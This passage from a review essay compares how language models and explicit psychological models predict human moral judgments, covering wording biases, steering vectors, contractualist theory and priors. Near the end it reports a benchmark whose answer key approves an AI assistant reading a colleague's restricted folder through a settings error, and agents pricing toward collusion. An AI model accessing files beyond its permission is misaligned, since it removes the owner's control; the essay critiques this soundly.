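Here *Ȳ* is the average proportion of "yes" answers. If people accept 60 percent of acts whose harm was inevitable and 45 percent of those whose harm was avoidable, inevitability has a weight of 0.15. For a language model, the researchers used its probability of answering "yes" where they could get it.

People were more accepting when the act also saved the main character. The answers of Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, seemed to lean the same way, but GPT-4's were more accepting when the act saved only others. The models' errors don't reveal this difference, because their mean absolute errors were almost equal, at 0.29 for Claude-v1 and 0.31 for GPT-4. Only ChatGPT's and GPT-4's answers reflected people's objection to personal force, and no model's answers clearly favored harm as a side effect.

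Misreading does not seem to explain GPT-4's errors. Nie and colleagues asked each model to explain wrong answers to ten moral stories. GPT-4 did not misstate the facts of any story, while the smallest model they checked did so for three.

MoCa also reports a prompt that raised a model's agreement with people but made it worse at separating acts they accepted from acts they rejected. The prompt, "James is a consequentialist," was the best result of an automatic search for one that would bring an early GPT-3.5 model closer to people. It raised agreement from 32 to 40 percent, counting "yes", "no" and "ambiguous" as separate answers. But the rate at which the model gave a higher probability of "yes" to an act most people accepted than to one most people rejected fell from 0.67 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. Agreement was also a weak measure on this test. People's answers made 29 of the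 62 dilemmas ambiguous, so calling every story ambiguous would have scored 47 percent, more than GPT-4's 42.

Each weight may reflect more than one factor, as Ann and Ben's example helps to explain. A weight is a difference between averages, and it isolates one factor only if the others are balanced. If most of the stories with personal force also use harm as a means, the weight for personal force will include some of the effect of harm as a means. Balance is hard to guarantee with 62 stories from four papers. This could be why Nie and colleagues found no clear preference for side effects in any model, while Fränken and colleagues, who changed one setting at a time, found a preference in GPT-4.

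Instructions can also affect how much weight people give each consideration. Sauter and Schirmer found that people responded about twice as strongly as models to a close relationship, but they had told their participants to rely on their immediate intuitions. People with more time to reflect might have given more weight to consequences, as the models did.

*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* used the same method to compare human and GPT-4 preferences. But *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers to moral questions can change when the options are called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgments do not hold up. An estimated weight for age or gender may partly reflect which option came first.

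### A preference for "no" and for doing nothing

The labels "(A)" and "(B)" have no moral meaning, so a model that responds to them is using a consideration that people would reject. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, tested for two considerations of this kind: whether an option means acting or leaving things as they are, and whether choosing it means answering "yes" or "no".

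In the first study described in Dolan's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (2025), 285 people in the United States and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine problems about cooperation, such as whether to save water in a drought. The second study, with another 474 people, used logically equivalent wordings of the dilemmas. The third, with 491 people, used everyday situations adapted from Reddit.

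404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* compares people's and models' answers to questions such as one about a job that you hate but that helps many people. On these questions, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required a change. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant carrying on as before. On the Reddit situations, reversing the question ("Was I wrong to do this?" or "Was I wrong not to?") produced a gap of 4.6 percentage points between people's "yes" and "no" answers, and gaps of 9.8 to 33.7 points in the four models.

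A model that tends to answer "no" regardless of the question can appear to agree with people's moral judgments. The majority verdict on Jin and colleagues' rule-breaking stories was usually "no", so such a model would get many of them right. It would get those same stories wrong if a researcher instead asked whether the act was unacceptable.

Researchers can reduce this error without retraining the model by asking the question in both wordings and averaging the answers. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 whether the question is "Should she quit?" or "Should she stay?" The answers imply probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 that she should stay, which average to 0.5. Averaging doesn't remove a preference for doing nothing, because she already has the job in both wordings.

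In their last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version Meta trained as a chatbot showed both biases, but Centaur and the version without chatbot training did not. The biases therefore seem to come from chatbot training. Centaur did not adjust its answers to many of Schröder and colleagues' rewordings, so a model can be unaffected by one kind of irrelevant consideration and still miss a relevant change.

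In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise the study for using only 13 pairs of dilemmas and a few models. They built 218 pairs and tested eight models. In one pair, a driver has hit a deer, and it lies suffering on the road. In the first version, the driver's friend will kill it humanely if told to. In the second, the friend will do so unless told to stop. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die in the second.

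The share of pairs with two "no" answers ranged from 6 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55 percent for Gemma 3 12B. It was lower in larger models of the same family, falling from 49 percent in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to 11 percent in the 70-billion-parameter version. But Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "yes" to both questions in 23 percent of pairs, and two "yes" answers are as inconsistent as two "no" answers.

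These results suggest that larger models may have less of the problem, but they don't show how models compare with people, because Lee and colleagues collected no human answers. They also chose dilemmas likely to provoke inconsistency. Because "no" always means doing nothing in their questions, a model that simply tends to say "no" gets the same score as one that prefers inaction.

### Moral concepts inside two open models

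Researchers can also look for considerations inside a model and change them. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this with versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 that have 8 and 7 billion parameters. They started from moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Their method has three steps:

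1. They give the model about 200 short scenarios for each concern, and a similar number about breaches of ordinary social norms. They record the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers.
2. They subtract the average activity for social norms from the average for one concern, such as care. The result, scaled to a standard length, is a "direction" for care.
3. They add a multiple of this direction to the model's activity while it answers a questionnaire about moral values:

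$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the normal activity, *v* is the direction and α sets the strength of the change.

In Llama, each unit of α raised the questionnaire score by 0.239 points for care, 0.191 for fairness and 0.187 for sanctity, but by only 0.081 for loyalty and 0.041 for authority. Yu and colleagues suspect that training a chatbot to be helpful and follow instructions makes loyalty and authority part of its ordinary norms, so little of them remains after the subtraction. They did not test this by comparing the model with a version that lacked that training.

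They then broke the activity down into narrower features, such as one for physical suffering, and changed the ten most closely related to each concern. This moved authority by 0.234 and loyalty by 0.301. In Qwen, the broad directions usually worked better than the narrower features. Neither kind of change lowered the models' scores on a general knowledge test by much.

This is evidence that the models contain something corresponding to these concerns, and that it affects their answers. But Yu and colleagues measured the effect only on a questionnaire, which asks about values in general. They did not show that the care direction affects a verdict on Hank or a queue-jumper, or that it influences such verdicts as much as care influences people's.

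Liga and colleagues found that a model can recognise a moral consideration without making much use of it. When asked whether a pair of phrases was about morality, prudence, manners, taste or evidence, their 14 models picked the right standard 81 to 92 percent of the time. But the parts of the models that produced moral verdicts also produced the other kinds of verdict. Removing the internal signal that marked a pair as moral weakened the preference for the morally better act in seven of the eight models tested this way, but only by 2 to 11 percent. Removing the shared parts had a much larger effect, eliminating 37 to 39 percent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios from ETHICS, compared with 1 to 3 percent for parts picked at random.

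This doesn't necessarily make the models unlike people, since psychologists disagree about whether people have a separate capacity for moral judgment or use a general capacity for judging conduct. The models in both studies are all small, so the leading models of 2026 may work differently.

### The same test for explicit models

An explicit model states its considerations openly, but people may not use them. Suppose Hank's formula, which compares the difference between the offer and the damage, has a rival that compares their ratio:

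$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (\beta \cdot \text{comp} / \text{offer})^{2}}$$

With the illustrative constants used earlier (γ = 0.002 and β = 2), the two formulas give these forecasts:

| Cost of the damage | Offer | Difference formula | Ratio formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $800 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| $500 | $1,200 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| $5,000 | $12,000 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The two formulas describe different ways of thinking, so at least one must describe people's thinking incorrectly. A study limited to inexpensive damage could not show which, because both formulas would fit the results. With both written down, a researcher can calculate in advance that their predictions will differ for a $12,000 offer for $5,000 of damage.

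In the kidney studies, for example, Cousins and colleagues' model, which allows for cutoffs, predicted hardly better than a logistic regression without them. The models' accuracy therefore doesn't show whether people use cutoffs. The evidence that they do comes mainly from interviews.

A regression that only adds up features could miss something that people and language models have in common. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) reports that ten language models' preferences between moral profiles differ from what adding up the profiles' parts would predict. People chose the models' favourite 91 percent of the time on one set of comparisons but only 62 percent on another, even though all ten models favoured the same profile.

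Explicit models of bargaining have some support beyond a good fit. For example, people's answers about what Hank owes form clusters, which a formula fitted to approval alone would not have predicted. Other evidence, such as the rise in approval when the stakes are very high, counts against the bargaining formula. No comparable experiment has tested whether the queue network's links describe steps in people's thinking.

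### When prediction is enough

Supporters of language models can reply that predicting people's answers does not require thinking like them. Wu and Dreher accept that these models may be useful for predicting some average responses, even if they are poor models of human psychology.

This is a good reply for planning research. A psychologist with 500 draft stories and enough money to test 50 could use a language model to pick those likely to divide opinion. If the forecasts are wrong, the psychologist will find out from the human answers and will have wasted only a few stories. Agrawal and colleagues used their neural network in a similar way, to find dilemmas that their explicit model got wrong.

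Prediction may also be enough for large numbers of routine cases. If a forum had already checked a model on many quarrels about shared rent, it could use the model to estimate how its users would judge another. It would need to keep collecting some human answers in case new kinds of quarrel appeared.

Matching answers are not enough to show why people judge as they do, or what would happen if one feature changed while the others stayed the same. Wu and Dreher cite a replication of 156 experiments in psychology and management in which language models reproduced the effects of single factors more reliably than interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another. Novel cases often depend on interactions. For example, a promise may matter more when the person who received it has died and can no longer release anyone from it.

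Advice also shouldn't depend on how the question is worded. Someone deciding whether to leave a job should get the same advice whether they ask about quitting or staying, but a model could match most people's verdicts across a thousand stories and still give advice that changes with the wording.

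## Finding what matters in a case no theorist designed

A neighbour's account of a quarrel might mention a fence, a dog, the weather, an unpaid loan and a stay in hospital. Before an explicit model can predict how people will judge the quarrel, somebody has to decide which of these facts to enter and which formula to use. The choice of formula matters because people might apply a rule about property, weigh up who got hurt, or imagine what the two neighbours would have agreed to. Psychologists made both decisions when they designed the stories about Hank and the lake. Explicit models can predict judgments in other kinds of case only if a person or a machine can make the same decisions for stories that nobody designed.

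### Relevant facts among irrelevant ones

Language models are the obvious candidates for picking out the relevant facts, because they can read any account. Kilov and colleagues argue that most tests of the models' moral ability don't measure this skill. A test story usually contains little except the relevant facts, so its writer has already done much of the selection.

They gave short stories to six language models and asked each model for five things:

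1. the features of the story that matter morally
2. a weight for each feature, with the weights adding up to 100
3. the reason each feature matters
4. an overall judgment
5. any further information that would help

People recruited online answered the same questions. The researchers kept the best of the four to six human answers to each story but used each model's first answer, so they compared the models with people near their best. Another 590 people then read pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five points.

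The first experiment used 12 stories from published research. No model did significantly worse than people on any of the five points, and several did better.

For the second experiment, the researchers wanted stories that no model could have seen and that did not signal what mattered. They took 30 accounts from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o rewrite them without morally loaded words. A moral philosopher then picked the best 12. In an earlier version of the paper, Kilov and colleagues list adding irrelevant information as one of three changes. The published version mentions three changes but lists only two. The omission is probably a mistake, since the abstract still mentions the irrelevant details.

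The table shows the researchers' scores converted into the probability that a judge would prefer a model's list of relevant features to the human one. A dash means the difference could be due to chance.

| | Published stories | New stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

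On the new stories, Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at weighting the features. All six models gave reasons and reached conclusions about as well as people did, and Gemini was better at asking for missing information. The researchers also collected answers from professional philosophers, but the judges did not significantly prefer these to the lay answers on any point.

If this result holds, language models are weakest at the task they are used for in a hybrid model, which is picking out the features that matter. GPT-4 chose useful features for Kwon and colleagues' rule-breaking stories, but those stories average about 50 words and contain little irrelevant detail.

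But the second experiment changed several things at once. The stories were both new and cluttered, most judges lived in Britain instead of North America, and the human answers came from a new group. If those 12 human answers happened to be better than the first 12, every model would look worse by comparison. Adding the same kind of clutter to half the published stories and half the new ones would show whether clutter or novelty caused the drop. The new stories may also have been easier for GPT-4o because it had rewritten them. All six models date from early 2025 or before.

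The judges agreed only moderately. On average, nearly three-quarters of them preferred the same answer, but with roughly 9 to 12 judges per comparison, random choices would put 61 to 64 percent on the same side. Kilov and colleagues add that differences in writing style may have influenced the judges.

A more basic difficulty is that the judges chose the list they found better, while a predictor needs the facts that change people's verdicts, and a persuasive list could contain few of them. Researchers could find these facts by deleting one at a time from a story and asking new people for a verdict. If deleting the unpaid loan lowers the share of people who side with the fence builder from 70 to 45 percent, the loan matters, whether or not anyone listed it. But testing 12 stories with ten candidate facts each would take 26,400 verdicts, assuming 200 people for every version, including the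 original.

### One ideal and several shortcuts

After establishing the facts of a case, people still have to choose how to judge them. *Resource-rational contractualism*, the theory by Levine, Chater, Tenenbaum and Cushman that treats rules and the weighing of consequences as shortcuts to agreement, also describes how people make this choice.

An ideal agreement leaves everyone affected better off, but it need not produce the largest total benefit. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would have no reason to agree. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard solution from game theory, maximises the product of the two gains. It gives each person five tokens, for gains of $5 and $10.

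People can avoid the effort of a real negotiation in two ways. They can imagine the negotiation or reuse the result of an earlier one. They can also settle something more general than the case in front of them, such as how much each person's welfare should count, or a rule for a whole class of acts. Combining these options gives nine methods:

| | Actually negotiate | Imagine negotiating | Reuse an earlier agreement |
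|---|---|---|---|
| This case only | Two friends agree how to split a cab fare | Someone takes a coworker's granola bar, sure that she would say yes | A student expects the professor to excuse lateness again |
| How much each person counts | A health agency debates how to share out scarce treatment | Someone asks whether a friend would feel undervalued | Parents divide a cake by the family's usual standard of equal shares |
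| A rule for a class of acts | Fishermen agree on limits to their catch | Someone asks "what if everybody did that?" | A doctor treats patients in order of arrival |

Effort and accuracy both generally fall from left to right and from top to bottom. The doctor's rule takes almost no thought, but it gives a poor answer when the last patient to arrive is the sickest.

The theory also suggests how people might find the relevant facts. If rules come from agreements, people can work backwards from a rule to its purpose. Levine, Chater and colleagues imagine a village where anyone may draw unlimited water from a nearby well but only one bucket a week from a distant one, unless they are pregnant or sick. A visitor could guess that the distant well's water is scarce and perhaps cleaner. The visitor could then guess that having a newborn baby would justify another exception, but owning a large bucket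 would not. This is a plausible account of how people handle unfamiliar rules, but the researchers leave testing it to future work.

### When more thought is worth the effort

The theory predicts that people will use more demanding methods when a situation is unusual, when a mistake would have serious consequences, or when they expect to gain personally from reopening an agreement. For example, someone with little seniority but a lot of influence might want to negotiate over a vacant office instead of letting the longest-serving colleague have it.

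In the paper that proposes applying this theory to AI, Levine and colleagues express the choice as a formula. The best method *m* is the one that maximises

$$E\left[\prod_{i=1}^{N} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

Here *x<sub>m</sub>* is the arrangement the method leads to, *Δu<sub>i</sub>* is how much person *i* gains from it, and *C* is the cost of using the method. The symbol ∏ means the gains are multiplied together, as in Nash's solution, and *E* means an average over what the decision-maker doesn't know.

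Suppose, with invented numbers, that following a rule gives two people gains of 2 and 3 and takes 1 unit of effort. Its score is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. Imagining a negotiation gives them gains of 4 each but takes 12 units of effort, so it scores 4 × 4 − 12 = 4, and the rule is the better choice. If every gain doubles, the rule scores 23 and the imagined negotiation scores 52, so the extra effort is worthwhile.

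To make such predictions about real people, a researcher would have to measure gains and mental effort on the same scale, which is hard. Multiplying one person's gains by ten may be only a change of units, and it leaves Nash's solution the same, but it can change which method scores higher. In the example with the original gains, it would change the scores to 59 for the rule and 148 for the imagined negotiation. The decision-maker also needs some idea of what a negotiation would achieve before deciding whether to imagine it.

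### Judgments that agreement does not explain

Levine, Chater and colleagues say that their theory leaves out some moral judgments. People condemn certain acts that harm nobody, such as eating particular foods, and they feel a duty to care for their own children that does not seem to come from bargaining. Lloyd argues in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory leaves out more than this, because many people think it is possible to wrong animals and people not yet born, who cannot negotiate. Lloyd adds that theories centred on rules or consequences can explain more judgments than Levine and colleagues allow.

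Unequal bargaining power is a problem for bargaining models even when everyone affected can negotiate. Levine, Chater and colleagues themselves raise the case of a worker who accepts very low pay in terrible conditions because the alternative is worse. Both sides gain from the deal, and Nash's solution favours the employer, but many people think the arrangement is wrong. Rompikuntla and Shivnekar, in *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, argue that explaining judgments about unequal parties requires standards of fairness that go beyond self-interest. If they are right, a bargaining formula without such standards will predict too much approval whenever one side is desperate.

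Another objection is that agreement may not be the ideal people are trying to approximate. Lieder, Cheung and Maier point out in *What is Morality for?* that other moral theories can also be combined with the idea of saving effort. For example, people might aim for the best overall consequences and use rules as a shortcut. Evidence that people think harder when more is at stake would then support the idea of saving effort without showing that they are trying to approximate agreement.

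Levine, Chater and colleagues reply to these and other commentaries in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*, where they revise the theory and say that the exchange has clarified its limitations.

The most damaging criticism for prediction may be about how people select a method. Kardos argues in *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* that mental capacity alone does not determine this choice, partly because simple habits and rules continue to influence people's decisions. Research on time pressure is consistent with this argument. If weighing consequences takes effort, people in a hurry should do it less, but Wu and colleagues note that while some studies found this, others found no effect or the opposite.

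### Ten patients and ten front doors

Wu and colleagues tested the prediction about stakes with 200 people in four groups of 50. Each group read one of two dilemmas in either a low-stakes or a high-stakes version.

In the triage dilemma, an urgent care doctor has ten patients waiting in line. Their symptoms range from low to medium severity in one version and from medium to high in the other. The first patient is never the sickest, and the gap in severity between them is the same in both versions. The doctor can treat patients in order without considering their symptoms, but must compare all ten to find the one with the greatest need.

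In the property dilemma described earlier, Hank would be paid either $50,000 or $5 million to paint ten neighbours' front doors blue. To decide, he can follow the rule about property or imagine a bargain with the neighbours.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to follow the rule and to break it. They also said in their own words whom the doctor should treat first, or how much Hank should give each neighbour if he accepted. Wu and colleagues asked three language models the same questions 50 times each. The table shows how average ratings changed from low to high stakes.

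| | People | GPT-4 | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient in line | 5.6 to 4.0 | 7.0 to 6.5 | 2.0 to 2.1 |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 to 5.4 | 3.4 to 4.8 | 6.5 to 6.3 |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 to 5.9 | 7.0 to 7.0 | 5.0 to 5.0 |
| Carry out the stranger's request | 4.4 to 5.3 | 3.3 to 3.8 | 3.5 to 5.1 |

The third model, GPT-3.5, often failed the comprehension questions, and in the triage dilemma it gave a usable rating no more than a third of the time.

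All four human averages moved in the direction the theory predicts. In the triage dilemma, people rated keeping to the line as more acceptable than treating someone else when symptoms were milder, but less acceptable when symptoms were severe. In the property dilemma, they still rated turning the stranger away above accepting $5 million. The evidence that higher stakes made turning him away less acceptable is weak, since the result was significant only because the researchers tested for a change in one direction.

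GPT-4's ratings moved in the same directions as people's in the triage dilemma, but it rated treating the first patient as more acceptable in both versions. GPT-4 always named that patient when Wu and colleagues asked whom the doctor should treat first. Mixtral favoured treating someone else even when nobody was seriously ill. A language model that weighs every patient's needs, however little is at stake, will predict people's judgments badly when they just follow the rule.

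The payments to the neighbours are more specific evidence of bargaining. When the offer was $5 million, people's answers clustered around giving the neighbours half. That cluster disappeared at $50,000, and more people suggested smaller shares that would probably cover little more than the damage. As in the earlier Hank experiments, an even split suggests that people imagined a negotiation. The models' answers barely changed with the size of the offer. GPT-4 usually gave the neighbours a small share, and Mixtral almost always gave them nothing.

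### Changing methods or changing answers

Wu and colleagues interpret the shifts as a change of method, but people could produce the same shifts without changing method at all. Suppose that a fraction *w* of people follow the rule and the rest weigh consequences. The share who accept treating someone else first is then

$$p = w \cdot a + (1 - w) \cdot b$$

where *a* is the acceptance rate among rule-followers and *b* the rate among those who weigh consequences. Let *a* be 0.1 and *b* be 0.9. If higher stakes reduce the proportion of rule-followers from 0.7 to 0.4, overall acceptance rises from 34 to 58 percent.

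Now suppose that the proportion of rule-followers is 0.3 at both levels of stakes. The others always weigh consequences, but they think making a seriously ill person wait is much worse than making a mildly ill person wait. If their acceptance rate rises from 0.44 to 0.79, overall acceptance again rises from 34 to 58 percent, even though nobody has put in more effort.

Keeping the gap in severity the same does not rule this out, because the same gap may matter more when the sickest patient is in danger. The property dilemma has a similar problem. Half the money is $2,500 for each neighbour in one version and $250,000 in the other. Both offers are well above the average price people ask for a blue door, but a stubborn neighbour might refuse the first and accept the second. Someone who imagined a negotiation in both versions could therefore reach a different answer in each.

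A better test would measure effort separately from the verdict, for instance by hiding each patient's symptoms until the participant clicks on them. Someone who applies the rule needs no clicks, while someone looking for the sickest patient needs up to ten. If higher stakes increased both the number of clicks and approval of treating someone else, that would be good evidence that people had changed method. Wu and colleagues suggest limiting people's time, or encouraging them to think for longer, as further tests.

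### Predicting the method in advance

Choosing the right method is sometimes unnecessary. Suppose someone at the back of the queue for a concert bathroom is about to be sick. Weighing consequences favours letting them through, the others in the queue would probably agree to it, and little would go wrong if everyone in that state did the same. A researcher could use any of these methods and predict that people would approve of the person going ahead.

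The choice of method matters when the methods disagree, but the theory implies little more about that choice than that people will rely less on rules as the stakes rise. It doesn't specify how high the stakes must be or how many people will change method. Even the predicted direction can be wrong. In a well-known version of the trolley problem, the only way to save five people is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path. The stakes are very high, yet most people say that pushing him is wrong, as a simple rule against killing would imply.

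The claim that people thought hard about what everyone would agree to can explain either verdict on the footbridge, so it cannot predict which one they will reach. A defender could say that people rejected pushing the man because they concluded that nobody would agree to live in a society where strangers may push them off bridges, and that may be true. But if most people had approved, the defender could have said they concluded that everyone would agree to improve their own odds of survival.

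To test whether the theory can predict which method people will use, researchers could write stories about several kinds of cases, such as queues, property and medical triage. In each story, a rule, the consequences and an imagined agreement would lead to different verdicts. Separate groups of people would rate how unusual each story is and how much is at stake. The researchers would then estimate how these ratings affect the proportion of people using each method, with clicks or a similar measure as a check.

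Researchers would next publish predictions for a new family of cases, such as disputes over inheritance, before collecting any verdicts on it. The theory would have to predict those verdicts better than a simpler model that assumes the same mix of methods everywhere. Researchers should also compare it with a language model given the same human answers. If the theory predicted better than both, they could use it to choose a formula for cases that nobody designed. If they had to estimate a new mix of methods for each family, they would need to survey people about every new kind of case before they could predict judgments of it.

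## Explicit models as priors and checks on AI systems

An explicit model that covers only one kind of case could still help in building an AI system. It could serve as a *prior*, a starting assumption that shapes what the system learns from a small number of examples. It could also serve as a check that flags the system's verdicts when they differ from the model's. As aAdiagnostic, it could be fitted to the system's own answers to show how the system weighs one consideration against another. Researchers have built and tested priors and diagnostics, though mostly outside moral judgment. Using an explicit model to check an AI agent's decisions is discussed below as a proposal.

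### Learning from a theory before learning from people

Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, built a prior for a neural network that predicts which of two gambles people will choose. Their first benchmark contained only 90 choice problems, and ordinary machine-learning methods did very badly on it when given only the odds and payoffs, so they generated about 100,000 more problems and used an existing psychological model, BEAST, to predict people's choices in each. They trained the network to reproduce those predictions, then trained it a little further on the human choices, in steps small enough to preserve what it had learned from BEAST.

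The network set new records on that benchmark and on a larger one with 210 problems. The prior also reduced errors on a new collection of more than 240,000 human judgments, so it helped even when data were fairly plentiful.

A moral version could start from Hank's formula. Researchers would use the formula to label 100,000 invented offers, train a network on the labels, and then train it further on a few hundred real answers. The labels would give the network a reasonable initial estimate of how money and damage affect acceptance, but no information about the effect of a threat to Hank's son, because the formula doesn't include one.

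A language model already has a prior learned from text, so an explicit prior would have to improve on that. In the kidney study that Fetzer reported, the researchers trained language models further on a small set of human decisions, without any formula. Before this, the models were less likely than people to choose the lighter drinker of two patients, and they never expressed indecision. Afterwards, they treated drinking much as people did, and a substantial share of their answers were indecisive. A fair test of an explicit prior would compare it with this simpler method, using the same human decisions.

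A prior can also come from other people's answers. In Kim and colleagues' Moral Machine model, a group's norm is the starting assumption about each member. Suppose a group gives saving a child a weight of 1, but one member's first eight answers suggest a weight of 3. If the norm counts for as much as eight answers, the estimate for that member is 2. It rises to 2.8 after 72 answers if they keep suggesting 3. The norm is a sensible first guess for someone in the group, but a poor one for someone from a place where 3 is typical. Kim and colleagues estimated a norm for Denmark from 99 Danish respondents, and applying it elsewhere would start every estimate from Danish judgments.

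### An agent that asks what would happen if both sides did it

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used formulas to shape a language model's behavior rather than its predictions. They wanted agents for markets and negotiations, and found that ordinary language models cooperated too readily in economic games and responded little to changes in the payoffs.

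They trained two versions of GPT-4o on small sets of examples, with answers calculated from a formula instead of collected from people. One version followed *homo economicus*, who maximises their own payoff. The other followed *homo moralis*, who also considers what would happen if everyone acted the same way. In its standard form, from the economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull, the second formula is

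$$u = (1 - \kappa)\,\pi(x, y) + \kappa\,\pi(x, x)$$

Here *x* is the agent's action, *y* is the other player's, and π(*x*, *y*) is the agent's payoff. The term π(*x*, *x*) is the payoff the agent would get if the other player took the same action. The constant κ sets how much this imagined case counts.

In an example game, two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat, but a player who cheats alone earns 5. A purely selfish agent (κ = 0) cheats against a cooperative partner because 5 is more than 3. With κ at 0.6, cheating is worth 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.6 and cooperating is worth 3, so the agent cooperates. Psychologists used a similar idea in the lake formula to predict people's verdicts, whereas here it sets the agent's goal.

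Lu and colleagues then tested both versions on problems unlike the training games. On dilemmas about self-driving cars, both versions' answers favored saving more lives, but they differed on buying a car programmed to do so. The selfish version's answers showed less willingness to buy one when the scenario put family at risk, while the moral version gave the same answer whoever was in the car.

In a simulated market with two sellers, the researchers compared the agents' prices with the price expected under competition. When the instructions hinted at collusion, all the agents charged more than the competitive price. The moral version charged the least, and the original GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price. When the instructions stressed competition, the selfish version charged the competitive price and the moral version charged less.

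These results show that a few examples computed from a formula can change behaviour in settings the examples didn't cover. They are weaker evidence about moral judgment, since the two formulas led to the same verdict on whom the car should save. They also don't show that either agent predicts people's verdicts better than the original model does, though the training wasn't meant to improve those predictions.

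### A proposal to align AI with imagined agreements

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine and colleagues propose building a whole theory of moral judgment into AI systems. Because an AI system affects people whose values conflict, they want it to act on what those people would agree to under fair conditions, so that no group simply imposes its views on the rest. Real negotiation is slow, so the system would usually follow a rule or simulate an agreement, choosing between these methods as the theory says people do.

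Levine and colleagues expect such a system to understand what rules are for. For example, an "emergency vehicles only" sign may allow an ordinary car carrying medical staff, but not an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend. The system could also recognise when a rule temporarily serves no purpose, such as a ban on noise after 10 pm when every neighbour has agreed to a noisy New Year's party.

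They tested part of the idea with four language models: DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They used 130 cases based on Hank's to develop the prompts and another 240 about AI agents for the main test. In one of the AI agent cases, a research assistant needs a single figure for a $1 million grant application. The figure is in a colleague's restricted folder, which a settings error has left readable, and the colleague can't be reached. According to the answer key, the assistant should use the figure. In a matching easy case, the folder holds confidential genetic data and reading it would save 15 minutes, so the correct answer is not to read it.

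Each model answered under four kinds of instruction:

- give a yes-or-no answer
- apply the most obvious rules
- simulate a negotiation among everyone affected
- choose between rules and a simulated negotiation, depending on how unusual the case is and how much is at stake

Levine and colleagues measured effort by the amount of text the models generated. Following rules took little text and worked well on easy cases but had low accuracy on hard ones. Simulated negotiation was almost always correct but took the most text. When models could choose the method, both the amount of text and the accuracy on hard cases fell between those of the other two approaches. The smallest model, o4-mini, gained the most from being able to choose.

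The near-perfect scores show that language models can carry out a contractualist procedure when told to, but they are not evidence that the verdicts are right, because Levine and colleagues wrote the answer key according to the same theory. The negotiation prompt also includes instructions to treat the imagined agreement as the moral answer and to ignore other ideas about rights. The keyed answer is yes in every hard case and no in every easy one, so a model could score perfectly by approving whenever the benefit was large and shared. Gemini 2.5 Flash also helped write the cases about AI agents, which may have made those cases easier for it.

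In the restricted-folder case, an assistant that opens private files whenever it expects the owner to agree will sometimes be wrong, and the owner can object only afterwards. People also benefit from knowing that an assistant will never open the folder. A contractualist could answer that sensible bargainers would insist on a strict rule for these reasons. But the prompt includes an instruction to assume that the decision need not set a precedent, which makes it easier to ignore what would happen if every AI assistant did the same.

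Levine and colleagues only sketch ways to go beyond prompting. Developers could train a model on worked examples of contractualist reasoning, or reward it for reaching good answers with little computation. They could also have several AI systems argue on behalf of different people, and have a human committee accept or reject the resulting agreements.

### Screening 1,000 verdicts

They also suggest a supervisory module that evaluates an AI agent's planned action before the agent carries it out. They expect checking the action against a specific rule to take less computation than fully assessing everyone's interests. An explicit model of moral judgment could serve as this module in the cases it covers by flagging any verdict that differs from its own.

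The value of such a check depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose a language model and an explicit model judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a verdict is an error if it differs from the majority's. The language model makes 100 errors and the explicit model makes 160. With only two possible answers, the models disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, and only then.

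If the errors are independent, the explicit model is wrong on 16 percent of the language model's 100 errors, so both are wrong in 16 cases. The models disagree on the other 84 errors and on the 144 cases in which only the explicit model is wrong. The check therefore flags 228 cases and catches 84 of the 100 errors.

If the explicit model instead shares half the language model's errors, both are wrong in 50 cases. The check flags 50 + 110 = 160 cases and catches 50 errors.

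| | Independent errors | Half shared | All shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models wrong | 16 | 50 | 100 |
| Only the language model wrong (errors caught) | 84 | 50 | 0 |
| Only the explicit model wrong (false alarms) | 144 | 110 | 60 |
| Total flagged | 228 | 160 | 60 |
| Error rate among cases not flagged | 2% | 6% | 11% |

Even with shared errors, the check finds more mistakes than random inspection. A reviewer would find 50 errors in the 160 flagged cases, compared with about 16 in 160 random cases. However, most flags are false alarms in every column, so a system should not automatically adopt the explicit model's verdict when the two disagree. With independent errors, doing so would correct 84 verdicts but make 144 correct ones wrong. A person, or a slower and more reliable method, has to examine the flagged cases.

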